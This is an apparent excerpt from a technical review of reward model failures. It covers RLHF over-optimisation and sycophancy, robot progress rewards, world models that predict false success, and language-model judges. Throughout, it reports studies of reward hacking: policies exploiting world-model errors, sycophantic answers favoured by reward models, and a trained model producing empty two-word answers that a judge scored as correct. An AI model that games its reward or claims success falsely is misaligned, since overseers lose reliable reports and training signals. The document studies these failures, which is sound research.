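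Best-of-n behaves in much the same way. It picks a false answer with a score of 1.0 whenever the samples include one, so it picks a correct answer 64% of the time with 4 samples, 44% with 16 and 4% with 64.

The tilt also explains why independent noise is fairly harmless. If the score is the true value X plus an error Z, the weight splits into exp(X/β) · exp(Z/β). When X and Z are independent and light-tailed, the error factor has the same average at every level of true value. The policy therefore reaches the same true value as it would if optimised on the true reward at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with independent, light-tailed errors and no upper bound on true value, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

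If a reward model's errors depend on a response's true quality, the error part no longer cancels. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats this case by giving responses at each level of true quality an extra weight that depends on how the spurious part of their score varies. In its two-response example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on its training data.

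All of this describes the exact optimum. A neural network trained for a limited number of steps only approaches it, and may learn behaviour that the starting policy never produced.

### Sycophancy as a tilt

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the tilt to answers that endorse a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, these answers become more common on a given prompt if their mean score is higher than that of answers that correct the user. With only two classes of answer, this is the same as exceeding the overall mean. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers that endorse the belief can make endorsement more common even if its mean score is lower. The size of the change also depends on the starting policy, because optimisation has little to amplify if that policy almost never endorses the belief.

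They tested this by adding a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

They then ran best-of-n separately on the prompts where agreement scored higher and on the rest. As n grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as predicted. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect. The 30–40% figure is harder to interpret because it is based on answers written under instructions to agree or to correct, and a policy's own answers may differ.

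Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the people who compare answers. If the reward model can fit people's choices perfectly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. A majority preferring agreement is not enough, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

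They also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing on a prompt. It subtracts β · log(M₁/M₀) from the score of every agreeing answer whenever that quantity is positive, where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers respectively. They have not tested this minimal version in training. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

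### What held-out accuracy can miss

Developers usually check a reward model on data held out from its training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low expected error on such data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. Regret is the amount by which a trained policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still produce a policy with large regret. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

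The two results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model in which good answers have a true value of 0 and bad ones −1. The reward model scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones a positive score, here +1. If the starting policy gives a bad answer one time in a thousand, the average squared error on its answers is only 0.004. But by the tilt formula, bad answers make up 0.3% of the optimal policy's output at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

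A reward model can rank the bad answers above the good ones on this data only if its average squared error is at least about 0.001. If bad answers were a thousand times rarer, a model with an error of 0.000004 could cause the same failure with enough optimisation, so no fixed error threshold is safe for every dataset.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two influences:

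regret ≤ (1/(2β)) · C · Var(error)

Regret here includes the KL penalty. Var(error) is the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled data. C is the largest factor by which any response could become more common than it was in that data, under the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on a path between them. In the example with β = 0.1, C is more than 950. A held-out test estimates the error but gives no information about C, which depends on how further optimisation changes the policy.

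Ranking accuracy has the same weakness. In the three-class example, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random from the starting policy, the reward model ranks them correctly 93% of the time, because most incorrect answers are muddled and easy to mark down. Yet the policy at β = 0.05 is almost always wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. When a reward was inaccurate only for those responses, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at small KL divergences but collapsed as the divergence grew.

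How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy improvement also depends on the test prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set predicted this improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 was even associated with smaller improvements.

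Labels can correct a reward model only if they cover the responses it scores wrongly. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, using a small number of ground-truth labels to correct a judge before training against it. Reward hacking persisted when they labelled the starting model's ordinary outputs, but lessened when they instead labelled outputs the optimised policy might produce, with extra weight on the rarer ones.

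## Why robot reward models score failures as successes

Most robot reward models learn from videos of successful demonstrations and are usually trained to predict how much of the video has elapsed. Such a model can give a failed attempt a high score because the robot moves much as it would in a successful one. Correcting a reward model requires labelled examples of the behaviour it overrates, and robot datasets contain very little of that behaviour.

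### Learning progress from elapsed time

A robot reward model takes an instruction and the camera frames recorded so far, and outputs a score. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, describe a typical design. One pretrained network encodes each frame as a list of numbers, another encodes the instruction, and a small network combines the two to predict progress. For each frame t, training minimises

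[R(o₁, …, oₜ; z) − t/T]² + [R(o′₁, …, o′ₜ; z)]²

Here o₁ to oₜ are the first t frames of a T-frame demonstration, z is its instruction, and o′ is a video of an unrelated task. The first term pulls the score towards t/T, the elapsed-time label from the opening section. The second pulls it towards zero when the video doesn't match the instruction.

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines value in the same way, which assumes that an expert approaches the goal at a steady pace. Under squared error, the best prediction for any view is the average fraction of the video that had elapsed in training frames that look like it. If a cup tilted over a plate usually appears about 80% of the way through demonstrations of pouring nuts, the model can score any cup tilted over a plate at about 0.8, wherever the nuts land. A frame's position in the video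 is an even easier cue for predicting progress. ReWiND's network receives a position tag only for the first frame, because it could "cheat" by reading progress off the tags if every frame had one.

### What successful demonstrations leave undecided

Two scoring rules can give the same scores on every demonstration but different scores on failures. For example, when the task is to put the red cup on the plate, one rule could score how much of its usual motion the arm has completed, and the other could score where the cup is. In the failed attempt below, the arm drops the cup just after the halfway point and finishes the motion without it. The scores are invented.

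| Share of video elapsed | Demonstration, either rule | Failure, scored by arm | Failure, scored by cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Both rules fit the demonstration perfectly. The training loss is a sum over training videos, and the failed attempt isn't one of them, so the loss is the same whether that attempt's final score is 1.00 or 0.20. Adding more demonstrations doesn't help, because both rules give them the same scores. Unrelated videos don't distinguish the rules either, because a model can give a drawer-opening video zero just by detecting that it shows a different task.

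The failure's score therefore depends on which rule the network learns. The arm is probably the easier cue, since it is large and its position tracks time closely, while the gripper often hides the cup. Training a success classifier on the same data wouldn't help, because if every matching video is a success, a model that labels them all as successes makes no errors.

Zhang and colleagues recognised that a model trained only on successes might reward failures highly, so they made artificial failures by rewinding videos. They play a demonstration up to frame i and then run it backwards, with a target of (i − t)/T at the t-th rewound frame. A grasp followed by its reversal looks like a dropped cup, and the target falls during the reversal. To test this method, they collected failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts on 17 simulated tasks absent from training. The rank correlation between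 the model's ordering of the three groups and the correct ordering was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without.

However, rewound videos don't show nuts scattered on the table or a bowl on its side, because every frame still comes from a successful attempt.

Real failures are scarce in public data. The largest collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and Lee and colleagues, who created artificial negatives for their own reward model, describe most such datasets as dominated by successes. Tian and colleagues give two reasons. First, collecting failures takes robot time and risks damage, whereas bad text is very easy to generate with a language model. Second, most robot policies learn by imitating experts, so dataset builders filter out failures. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) instead trains a reward model to predict the type and outcome of a failure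 and whether the robot recovered, as well as progress and success.

### Three reward models against human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested how closely reward models agree with people about real robots. They chose one model from each of three families:

- ReWiND, which they trained on demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment.
- GVL, the method of Ma and colleagues, which shows a general vision-language model the frames in shuffled order and asks for a score for each. Tian and colleagues used GPT-5.
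- Dopamine, a fine-tuned vision-language model. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes its training on 35 million samples to predict relative progress between two states. It also needs an image of the goal, which Tian and colleagues took from a successful rollout that they then left out of the test.

The human judgments came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators run several unidentified policies on the same task from similar starting positions and score each rollout from 0 to 100. The test covered 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. Tian and colleagues added up a reward model's scores over each rollout, then checked whether the totals ranked each pair of rollouts as the evaluator had. Random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly.

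On pick-and-place tasks, the three models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The results for the harder tasks are based on less data, with 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks.

The evidence that the scores were too high comes from how they changed during individual failures, since these figures only measure ordering. In one video, which Tian and colleagues recorded, their robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another video, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

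Adding up scores may also explain some of the disagreement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* that summing scores that are never negative favours longer rollouts. If failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, they would have higher totals even with reasonable scores for each frame.

### Adding failures to the prompt

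GVL needs no training, so Tian and colleagues could give it examples of failure in its prompt. They tried three versions, each adding to the one before.

| Added to the prompt | Effect on ordering accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Written descriptions of common failures at the task | Little or none |
| Also frames from real failures | About 8% better on simple tasks such as pick-and-place |
| Also a score for each frame of a failure | About 10% better even on tool use and pouring |

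The descriptions summarised what RoboArena's evaluators had written about each task. The frame-by-frame scores were harder to get, because evaluators give only one score per rollout. Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of rollouts ten times, kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the evaluator had, and used the worse rollout's scores as the example. With such an example in the prompt, GVL's score dropped sharply when a robot let go of a whiteboard wiper, an error the model missed without the example.

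This shows that a few real failures can change the scores without retraining. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, and human preferences on those tasks determined which scores to use. The gain may be smaller on a task that nobody has evaluated yet.

### Why frame order is a poor test

Developers could miss these errors because a common test of robot reward models uses only videos of successful attempts. The test, which Ma and colleagues introduced as value-order correlation (VOC), measures the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in an expert video. It runs from −1 to 1. They wanted a measure that worked across hundreds of tasks and robots, where training a policy for each would be impractical. Before that, researchers had mostly judged by eye whether a few score curves rose smoothly.

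In the red-cup table, both scoring rules get a perfect VOC of 1 on the demonstration, so VOC does not distinguish them. It also does not show whether scores are too high, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A model whose scores rise from 0 to 0.1 gets the same VOC as one whose scores rise from 0 to 1.

The test is even more misleading on failed attempts. On the one in the table, the arm rule again gets 1, while the cup rule gets −0.74 because it correctly lowers its score after the drop. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) warns that VOC can penalise correct decreases, and *HELP* (2026) computes it only on expert videos, because progress rises steadily with time only in flawless demonstrations.

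*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the test can mislead. One of its baselines ignores the images and raises its score steadily with time. The table compares this baseline with TOPReward and with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI. TOPReward scores a video by the probability that a vision-language model would answer "True" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. The paper multiplies all results by 100. The last column averages the correlation over a video played forwards and then backwards, where scores should rise and then fall.

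| Scorer | Frame order (VOC) | Success scores above failure | Forwards then backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time only | 100 | 51 | 0 |
| TOPReward, 32 billion parameters | 94 | 60 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | 90 | 96 |

A model with a high VOC can therefore be good or bad at recognising success, and choosing models by VOC can even favour the one that is worse at it. When Zhang and colleagues gave ReWiND's network a position tag for every frame, its correlation with time on unseen demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its rank correlation across failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

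Playing videos backwards detects reward models that only count frames. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a check. But a model that scores progress from the arm's position would also pass, because the arm's movement is reversed too.

GVL shuffles the video frames to avoid the frame-counting problem. When Ma and colleagues showed their vision-language model the frames in order, its scores rose whatever happened in the video, and VOC was much the same for successes and failures. With shuffling, they could treat a low VOC as a sign of failure, and they classified rollouts of simulated two-armed tasks this way with 71% accuracy, or 75% with one example in the prompt.

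They also found that VOC predicted how useful the scores were for training. On seven real tasks with ten trials each, weighting the training data by GVL's scores helped on four, made no difference on one, and hurt on the two with the lowest VOC. However, all the training data in that experiment came from successful demonstrations, so the scores only had to be higher for the more useful steps of a success. Reinforcement learning also requires lower scores for failures.

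### Missing failures, weak grounding or the wrong target

Tian and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing failure data. Another explanation is that vision-language models are poor at grounding, which means connecting the words of an instruction to the objects and events in a video. Their prompting test partly supports both explanations. Including real failures in the prompt improved the scores, but written descriptions of the same failures barely helped. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could not match the words to what the robot was doing.

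Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that perception is not the main limit. They tested one small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in three ways on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well its scores separated successes from failures, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the scores are unrelated to the outcome. The model reached 0.21 when prompted as in GVL and 0.20 when prompted as in TOPReward. It reached 0.98 after training on successful and failed rollouts labelled only by their final outcome. The images evidently contained enough information to tell successes from failures, and a model of this size could learn to use it.

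This comparison changes both the data and the training target, and it also trains the model on the benchmark used to test it. Training on the benchmark may by itself account for much of the gain. Robometer, which also predicts progress, went from 0.03 to 0.85 when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the benchmarks. Simulated scenes are also easier to interpret than real ones.

Grounding is still a separate weakness, even in models that recognise success well. Liu and colleagues took videos of successful rollouts and changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. The score should rise more under the true instruction than under any of the four altered ones. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked a success above a failure in 90% of pairs but passed this test on only 47% of videos, compared with about 21% for random scores. It did worst when only the object changed. The larger version of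 Dopamine's successor ranked 86% of pairs correctly but passed on about 1% of videos, mostly because changing the instruction left its score unchanged. It measures progress against a reference demonstration, so it can rank outcomes well even though the instruction has little effect on its scores. A model like this may score a robot that moves the wrong object as a success, an error covered in a later section.

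Tian and colleagues also consider whether cameras miss important information, such as force or touch, but reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without it. This reply is reasonable for a spilled cup, but RoboArena's evaluators run the trials themselves and may see more than the cameras record. Tian and colleagues also object to estimating the reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, arguing that a false-positive rate is extremely hard to calibrate without examples of failure.

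The remaining possible cause is the use of progress as a substitute for success, but the evidence suggests that the problem is how progress is labelled rather than progress itself. In the simulated comparison described in the opening section, Lee and colleagues found that learned progress rewards trained policies better than learned success-or-failure rewards. Their progress labels came from the simulator, which tracks object positions, rather than from elapsed time. *Robometer* (2026) likewise reports that predicted progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something.

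Current models still tend to reward effort. Liu and colleagues recorded robots making a mistake and then repairing it, failing to repair it or carrying on regardless. A model passed a recording only if its scores moved in the right direction at every stage. The best model passed 39% of recordings, compared with 17% for random scores. Several models, including Dopamine's successor, raised their scores during a repair attempt more reliably than they lowered them after it failed.

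Better progress labels would help, but only for what they measure. A label based on the lid's distance from the table would still rise as the lid hit the bowl, unless it also accounted for the collision.

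## Rewards computed on predicted futures

Trials on a real robot are slow and can damage the hardware, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. Many developers therefore train robot policies partly on videos generated by a world model, which predicts what would follow from given actions. A reward model then scores the videos. The score can be wrong because the reward model scores the video incorrectly or because the video shows an outcome the actions would not produce.

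### Training in imagination

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Starting from a real image, it proposes eight actions. The world model, an adapted video generator, produces the next eight frames from those actions and a few earlier frames. The policy responds to the new frames with eight more actions, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. A classifier then checks the generated frames for success. Training compares a group of these generated attempts and makes the actions in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

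The method can work well. Jiang and colleagues trained the world model for two pick-and-place tasks on a real arm, using 150 real rollouts per task. Training the policy inside that model raised its success on the real arm from 37 of 60 trials to 55 of 60.

The world model bases each prediction on frames it generated itself, so small errors accumulate. As the policy changes, its actions also move away from those in the world model's training data. Jiang and colleagues show a grasp that succeeds in the generated video and fails on the real robot. If training rewards the policy for such successes, the policy learns actions that only look successful in generated video.

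### Two places to lose the outcome

Suppose the predicted video shows success with probability p when the actions would really succeed, and with probability q when they would really fail. The reward model accepts a video that shows success with probability s, and one that shows failure with probability f. If its verdict depends only on what the video shows, the chances that it accepts a rollout are

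Real success: ps + (1 − p)f

Real failure: qs + (1 − q)f

The difference is (p − q)(s − f). If either factor is zero, the reward carries no information about the outcome. A perfect judge has s = 1 and f = 0, so the difference is p − q. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.85, for example, it accepts 95% of real successes and 85% of real failures. Testing the reward model on real videos would not reveal this problem, because it measures only s and f.

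Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, measured errors in the predicted video and the predicted reward separately. For a robot pushing a cube into a dustpan, the outcome in the predicted video matched the real outcome in 84% of 50 samples, and the predicted reward matched the real outcome in 78%.

### How widespread the bias is

World models learn from much the same success-heavy robot data as reward models, so they may predict success whatever the robot does. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias and tests for it in 12 configurations of robot world models and general video generators. It alters successful actions in one of six ways that should cause failure: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an overshot approach. Vision-language models, checked against human labels, then judge whether the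 predicted video still shows success. They judge that it does for 13% to 87% of the altered actions, depending on the world model.

Using a larger model did not reliably reduce false successes. In the DreamDojo family of world models, the false-success rate was 51% at 2 billion parameters and 87% at 14 billion. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the rate at which the smaller model showed completed tasks under normal actions from 14% to 92%, but it also raised the false-success rate from 51% to 77%. These two measures cannot be on the same scale, because the original model would then have completed tasks more often under bad actions (51%) than under normal ones (14%).

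The ranking of models may also be misleading. General video generators received the failure as a written description, which may be easier to follow than motor commands. One of them, Wan 2.1, had the lowest rate of false successes, 13%, but it showed a completed task in only 58% of normal cases.

MiraBench also assumes that the altered actions fail. Xu and colleagues, who diagnosed insensitivity in released world models, tested the same six kinds of alteration in the LIBERO simulations. Even at the highest severity, 178 of 336 altered sequences succeeded. The robots and tasks differ from MiraBench's, but some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as biased may have been correct.

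### Two actions from one starting point

Xu and colleagues define insensitivity by comparing two action sequences from the same context, meaning the same camera history and task. When executed, one sequence, a⁺, succeeds and the other, a⁻, fails. A model is failure-insensitive if its predictions do not distinguish them. Some world models also output a value V(x, a), which estimates how well actions a will turn out in context x. For these models, Xu and colleagues measure the success-failure value gap over N pairs:

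Gap = (1/N) Σ [V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Both values in a pair share a context, so a positive gap cannot arise merely because some scenes are easier than others.

Ordinary training data need not produce a gap. Suppose the data contain only one action for each context, so that a = π(x). Then for any predictor f(x, a), the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and has the same training loss. If every recorded image of a gripper holding a cup precedes a successful placement, the image alone is enough to predict that the cup will reach the plate. The data do not determine what the model should predict if the gripper opens early.

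A predictor cannot reach a low loss by ignoring the action when it trains on pairs that differ only in the action and contain one success and one failure. Suppose the model outputs a number u, which the logistic function turns into a probability of success, and trains with the usual logistic loss. If it ignores the action, it must give both members of a pair the same u, so its loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−u)) + log(1 + e^u), which is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If its output for the success is higher by g, it can reduce the loss to 2 log(1 + e^(−g/2)), which is about 0.25 when g = 4.

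The argument covers only what the data require of a network, and a real network may do better. It can learn something about untried actions from similar contexts, and a partly random policy may already have tried several actions in the same situation.

### Repairing a released model

The repair method, CureWM, creates the missing comparisons. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations from the LIBERO-Goal suite and altered the actions after a chosen moment, at several levels of severity. They ran every altered sequence in the simulator and added the resulting 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 original training records. They then continued training a released model, Cosmos Policy, with its original loss. They trained a baseline for the same number of extra steps on the original records alone.

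Cosmos Policy predicts the state that follows a set of actions, then gives that state a value. The table lists the baseline's result before the repaired model's.

| Test suite | Failures valued above 0.5 | Successes valued at 0.5 or below | Value gap | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 |
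| LIBERO-Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model's ability to tell successes from failures improved from chance to a useful but far from reliable level. The improvement partly carried over to two suites that had supplied no altered sequences. It did not carry over to LIBERO-10, where the model still rejected nearly every success. Looking only at the model's low optimism on that suite would hide this defect.

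The 30% figure is the best of four repair runs, which ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. The test is also easier than it looks, because only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training data. Most of the gain came from weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists. For tilted wrists, the repaired model also rejected 68% of successes, up from 35% before the repair, so it had become more likely to predict failure overall as well as better at telling failures from successes.

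The predicted images improved less than the values. On the first set of 231 test failures, the share that were overvalued fell from 73% to 28%, but the share whose predicted images looked more like success than failure fell only from 56% to 45%. A separate judge given only those images would still see many failures that looked like successes.

Training on other failures was much less effective. The original records contained 300 failed rollouts, and showing the model these more often left optimism at 78%. Xu and colleagues then compared 140 new failures from the policy with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, matching the number per task, the successful replays and the length of training. The policy's failures reduced optimism from 79% to 67%, but they also lowered the values of successes, so the gap between successes and failures reached only 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered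 demonstrations. However, the test failures were also altered demonstrations, which favours that training set. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of failure, so the shared starting point may not fully explain the result.

Executing the altered sequences also mattered. When Xu and colleagues labelled them all as failures without checking, optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, compared with 17% under the proper repair. But the average value of successful actions in training fell to 0.147, and the gap on the test set was 0.103 instead of 0.282.

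### Results on a real arm

Xu and colleagues repaired Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts video but not value, for a Franka arm that picks up and places a cup. They compared its final predicted images with recorded images from a successful and a failed execution, and counted a prediction for a failing action as optimistic if it was closer to the success. A baseline trained only on unaltered successes was optimistic in 27 of 30 cases, and the repaired model in 10 of 30.

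Image distance is a crude measure of success, so three people judged videos from the first 15 cases without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 failing actions appeared to succeed in the unrepaired model's videos, and none did in the repaired model's videos. The distance measure also gave a lower count for the repaired model, but its counts were higher than the human ones for both models, at 13 unrepaired and 6 repaired.

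The repaired model also had more training data than the baseline, 145 recordings against 31. With the 24 successful altered sequences added to its training data, the baseline was still optimistic in all 15 cases of the first evaluation, so extra successes alone do not explain the repair. Repairing the model on cups did not help when the arm had to pick up a cube.

### From better predictions to better control

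Xu and colleagues did not establish that the repair makes robots more successful. On LIBERO, average task success was 96.6% after the repair and 96.8% for the baseline, which left little room for improvement. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the repair that produced the largest value gap reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Cosmos Policy predicts and acts with the same network, so training it to recognise failures can also change how the robot moves.

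A broader set of altered sequences did less damage. It raised AUROC for detecting failures in RoboCasa from 0.634 to 0.839, and 25 of 30 attempts at the drawer task succeeded. But when the system used predicted values to choose among candidate actions, the gain in task success was not statistically established.

A different method has better evidence of control gains. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to tell a world model's rollouts from recordings of the same actions, then trained the world model to reduce the difference. AUROC for ranking successful above failed action sequences rose from 0.712 to 0.849. On four real-robot tasks, policies trained inside the improved model succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the starting policy, and 12 points more often than policies trained inside the unimproved model. The method also made the images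 and object positions more accurate, so better recognition of failure may explain only part of the gains.

### Checking imagined rewards against real outcomes

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when its input is a predicted video instead of a real one. They used 384 starting states in LIBERO, each with five candidate action sequences of at most eight commands, or 0.4 seconds of movement. They executed every candidate in the simulator and graded it on progress, choice of object and goal, handling, safety and steadiness. Then they trained reward models to predict the grade from different inputs and counted how often the candidate with the highest predicted grade also had the highest actual grade.

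| Input to the reward model | Correct top choices |
| --- | --- |
| First image, instruction and actions | 29.9% |
| The same, plus the predicted video | 33.1% |
| The same, plus the real video | 50.5% |

The real video added about 21 percentage points, compared with only three for the predicted video. Even with real video, the reward model was wrong about half the time.

Kong and colleagues used the predicted grades to choose examples for a policy to imitate. Each starting state already had one example, which a candidate could replace. Always taking the candidate with the highest predicted grade led to 310 replacements, 219 of which were worse than the examples they replaced. This is the selection effect described in an earlier section, where the highest of several scores is likely to be an overestimate.

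A second model, the auditor, was trained on labels from real executions to catch the worst overestimates. A candidate counts as a dangerous overestimate if its predicted grade is at least 0.58, its real grade is at most 0.42 and the difference is at least 0.20. The auditor uses only the reward model's predictions, measures of their uncertainty and simple diagnostics of the predicted video, because the real outcome would not be available at the time of choice. It ranked dangerous overestimates above other replacements with an AUROC of 0.77.

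A stricter rule replaced the existing example with the highest-scoring candidate only if the candidate's predicted grade was more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk score was at most 0.50. Of the 111 replacements made under this rule, 59 were still worse than the examples they replaced. The average real grade of the chosen examples was no higher than under the simpler rule, because the stricter rule also rejected many good candidates.

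The policies' average success nevertheless rose, from 73.25% after training on the existing examples to 74.78% with the 0.15 margin alone and 76.25% with the auditor as well. The auditor therefore contributed about half of the three-point gain. The gain was uneven across the four suites, with success rising by 5.7 points on the long tasks and falling by one point on LIBERO-Goal.

A strength of this design is that the policy imitates real executions of the chosen actions, so a wrong choice can supply a poor example but not a physically impossible one. In this experiment, however, the simulator had already executed every candidate, and the real videos would have been a better basis for choosing. The method saves robot time only if the auditor remains accurate for candidates that nobody has executed.

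Kong and colleagues also applied the auditor to 60 sets of real-robot recordings. The number of selected executions that completed the task without a collision or other error rose from 35 to 42. Since the videos were real, the result supports using an auditor to check a reward model but does not test the world model.

### Discarding, discounting and retraining

Other systems train the policy directly on rewards from predicted futures and try to limit the influence of bad predictions. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks each apparent success by having the world model generate a second video from the same actions with fresh random noise. If the judge labels the second video a failure, training ignores that rollout. With a world model that had not been trained on the test tasks, the policy's average success rate was 52.3% with this check and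 49.4% without it.

The check works best on errors that vary between passes. If a failing action independently appears to succeed with probability q on each pass, it appears to succeed on both with probability q². At q = 0.5 the check halves the number of false successes, but at q = 0.9 it removes only a tenth of them. If the world model always predicts success, the check removes none. Ensembles of reward models, covered in a later section, have a similar weakness when all their members make the same mistake.

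Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward instead of discarding the rollout. They train a network to estimate how far a generated clip departs from what a real recording would show in motion, depth and appearance. If R is the original reward and H is this estimate, between 0 and 1, the new reward is

(1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, average success on three LIBERO suites was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the same kind of training without the discount. On LIBERO-Goal, success was 64.0% without the discount, 61.6% with α = 0.3, and 66.2% with a stronger discount, α = 1. At α = 0.3, even the least reliable clip keeps 70% of its reward, so a clip that wrongly predicts success still gets a much higher reward than one that correctly predicts failure, which gets zero.

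Image quality would be a poor substitute for this estimate. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on 50 clips that people had labelled as faithful or hallucinated. Their own detector reached an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality reached 0.31, so it tended to rate the hallucinated clips as better looking than the faithful ones.

Retraining the world model on the policy's own rollouts addresses the model's prediction errors directly. Jiang and colleagues did this once, partway through training, after collecting 1,000 real rollouts per suite from the improved policy. On LIBERO-Spatial, the final policy succeeded 81.5% of the time with the retraining and 71.0% without it.

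*World-VLA-Loop* repeats the cycle and emphasises near misses, in which the robot almost completes the task. After two rounds, real success rose from 13.3% to 50.0% at placing a cup and from 26.7% to 53.3% at pushing a cube, with 30 trials per task. In the first round, the cube policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model mispredicted the result of that movement. Rollouts from this policy gave the world model examples of the mistake, and the policy trained in the next round pushed more precisely.

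## Language-model judges that reward the appearance of success

A world model can hide a failure by predicting a video in which the robot succeeds. A language-model judge usually works from a record of what really happened, but the policy wrote much of that record and may falsely claim success. How much other evidence the judge has depends on the task.

| Task | What the judge sees | What settles the outcome |
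| --- | --- | --- |
| Question with a known answer | Question, reference answer and response | Whether the response matches the reference answer |
| Computer session | Instruction, some screenshots, and usually the agent's actions and reasoning | The state of the machine or website |
| Software repair | Problem description, the agent's steps and its code changes | How the program behaves when it runs |

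### Empty answers that a judge marks correct

Language-model judges can fail even when they only have to compare a response with a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from training a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and a "yes" earned a reward of 1. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), and the KL divergence surged despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the same two-word phrase announcing a line of thought, with no reasoning or answer. The judge marked about 90% of the trained model's responses correct.

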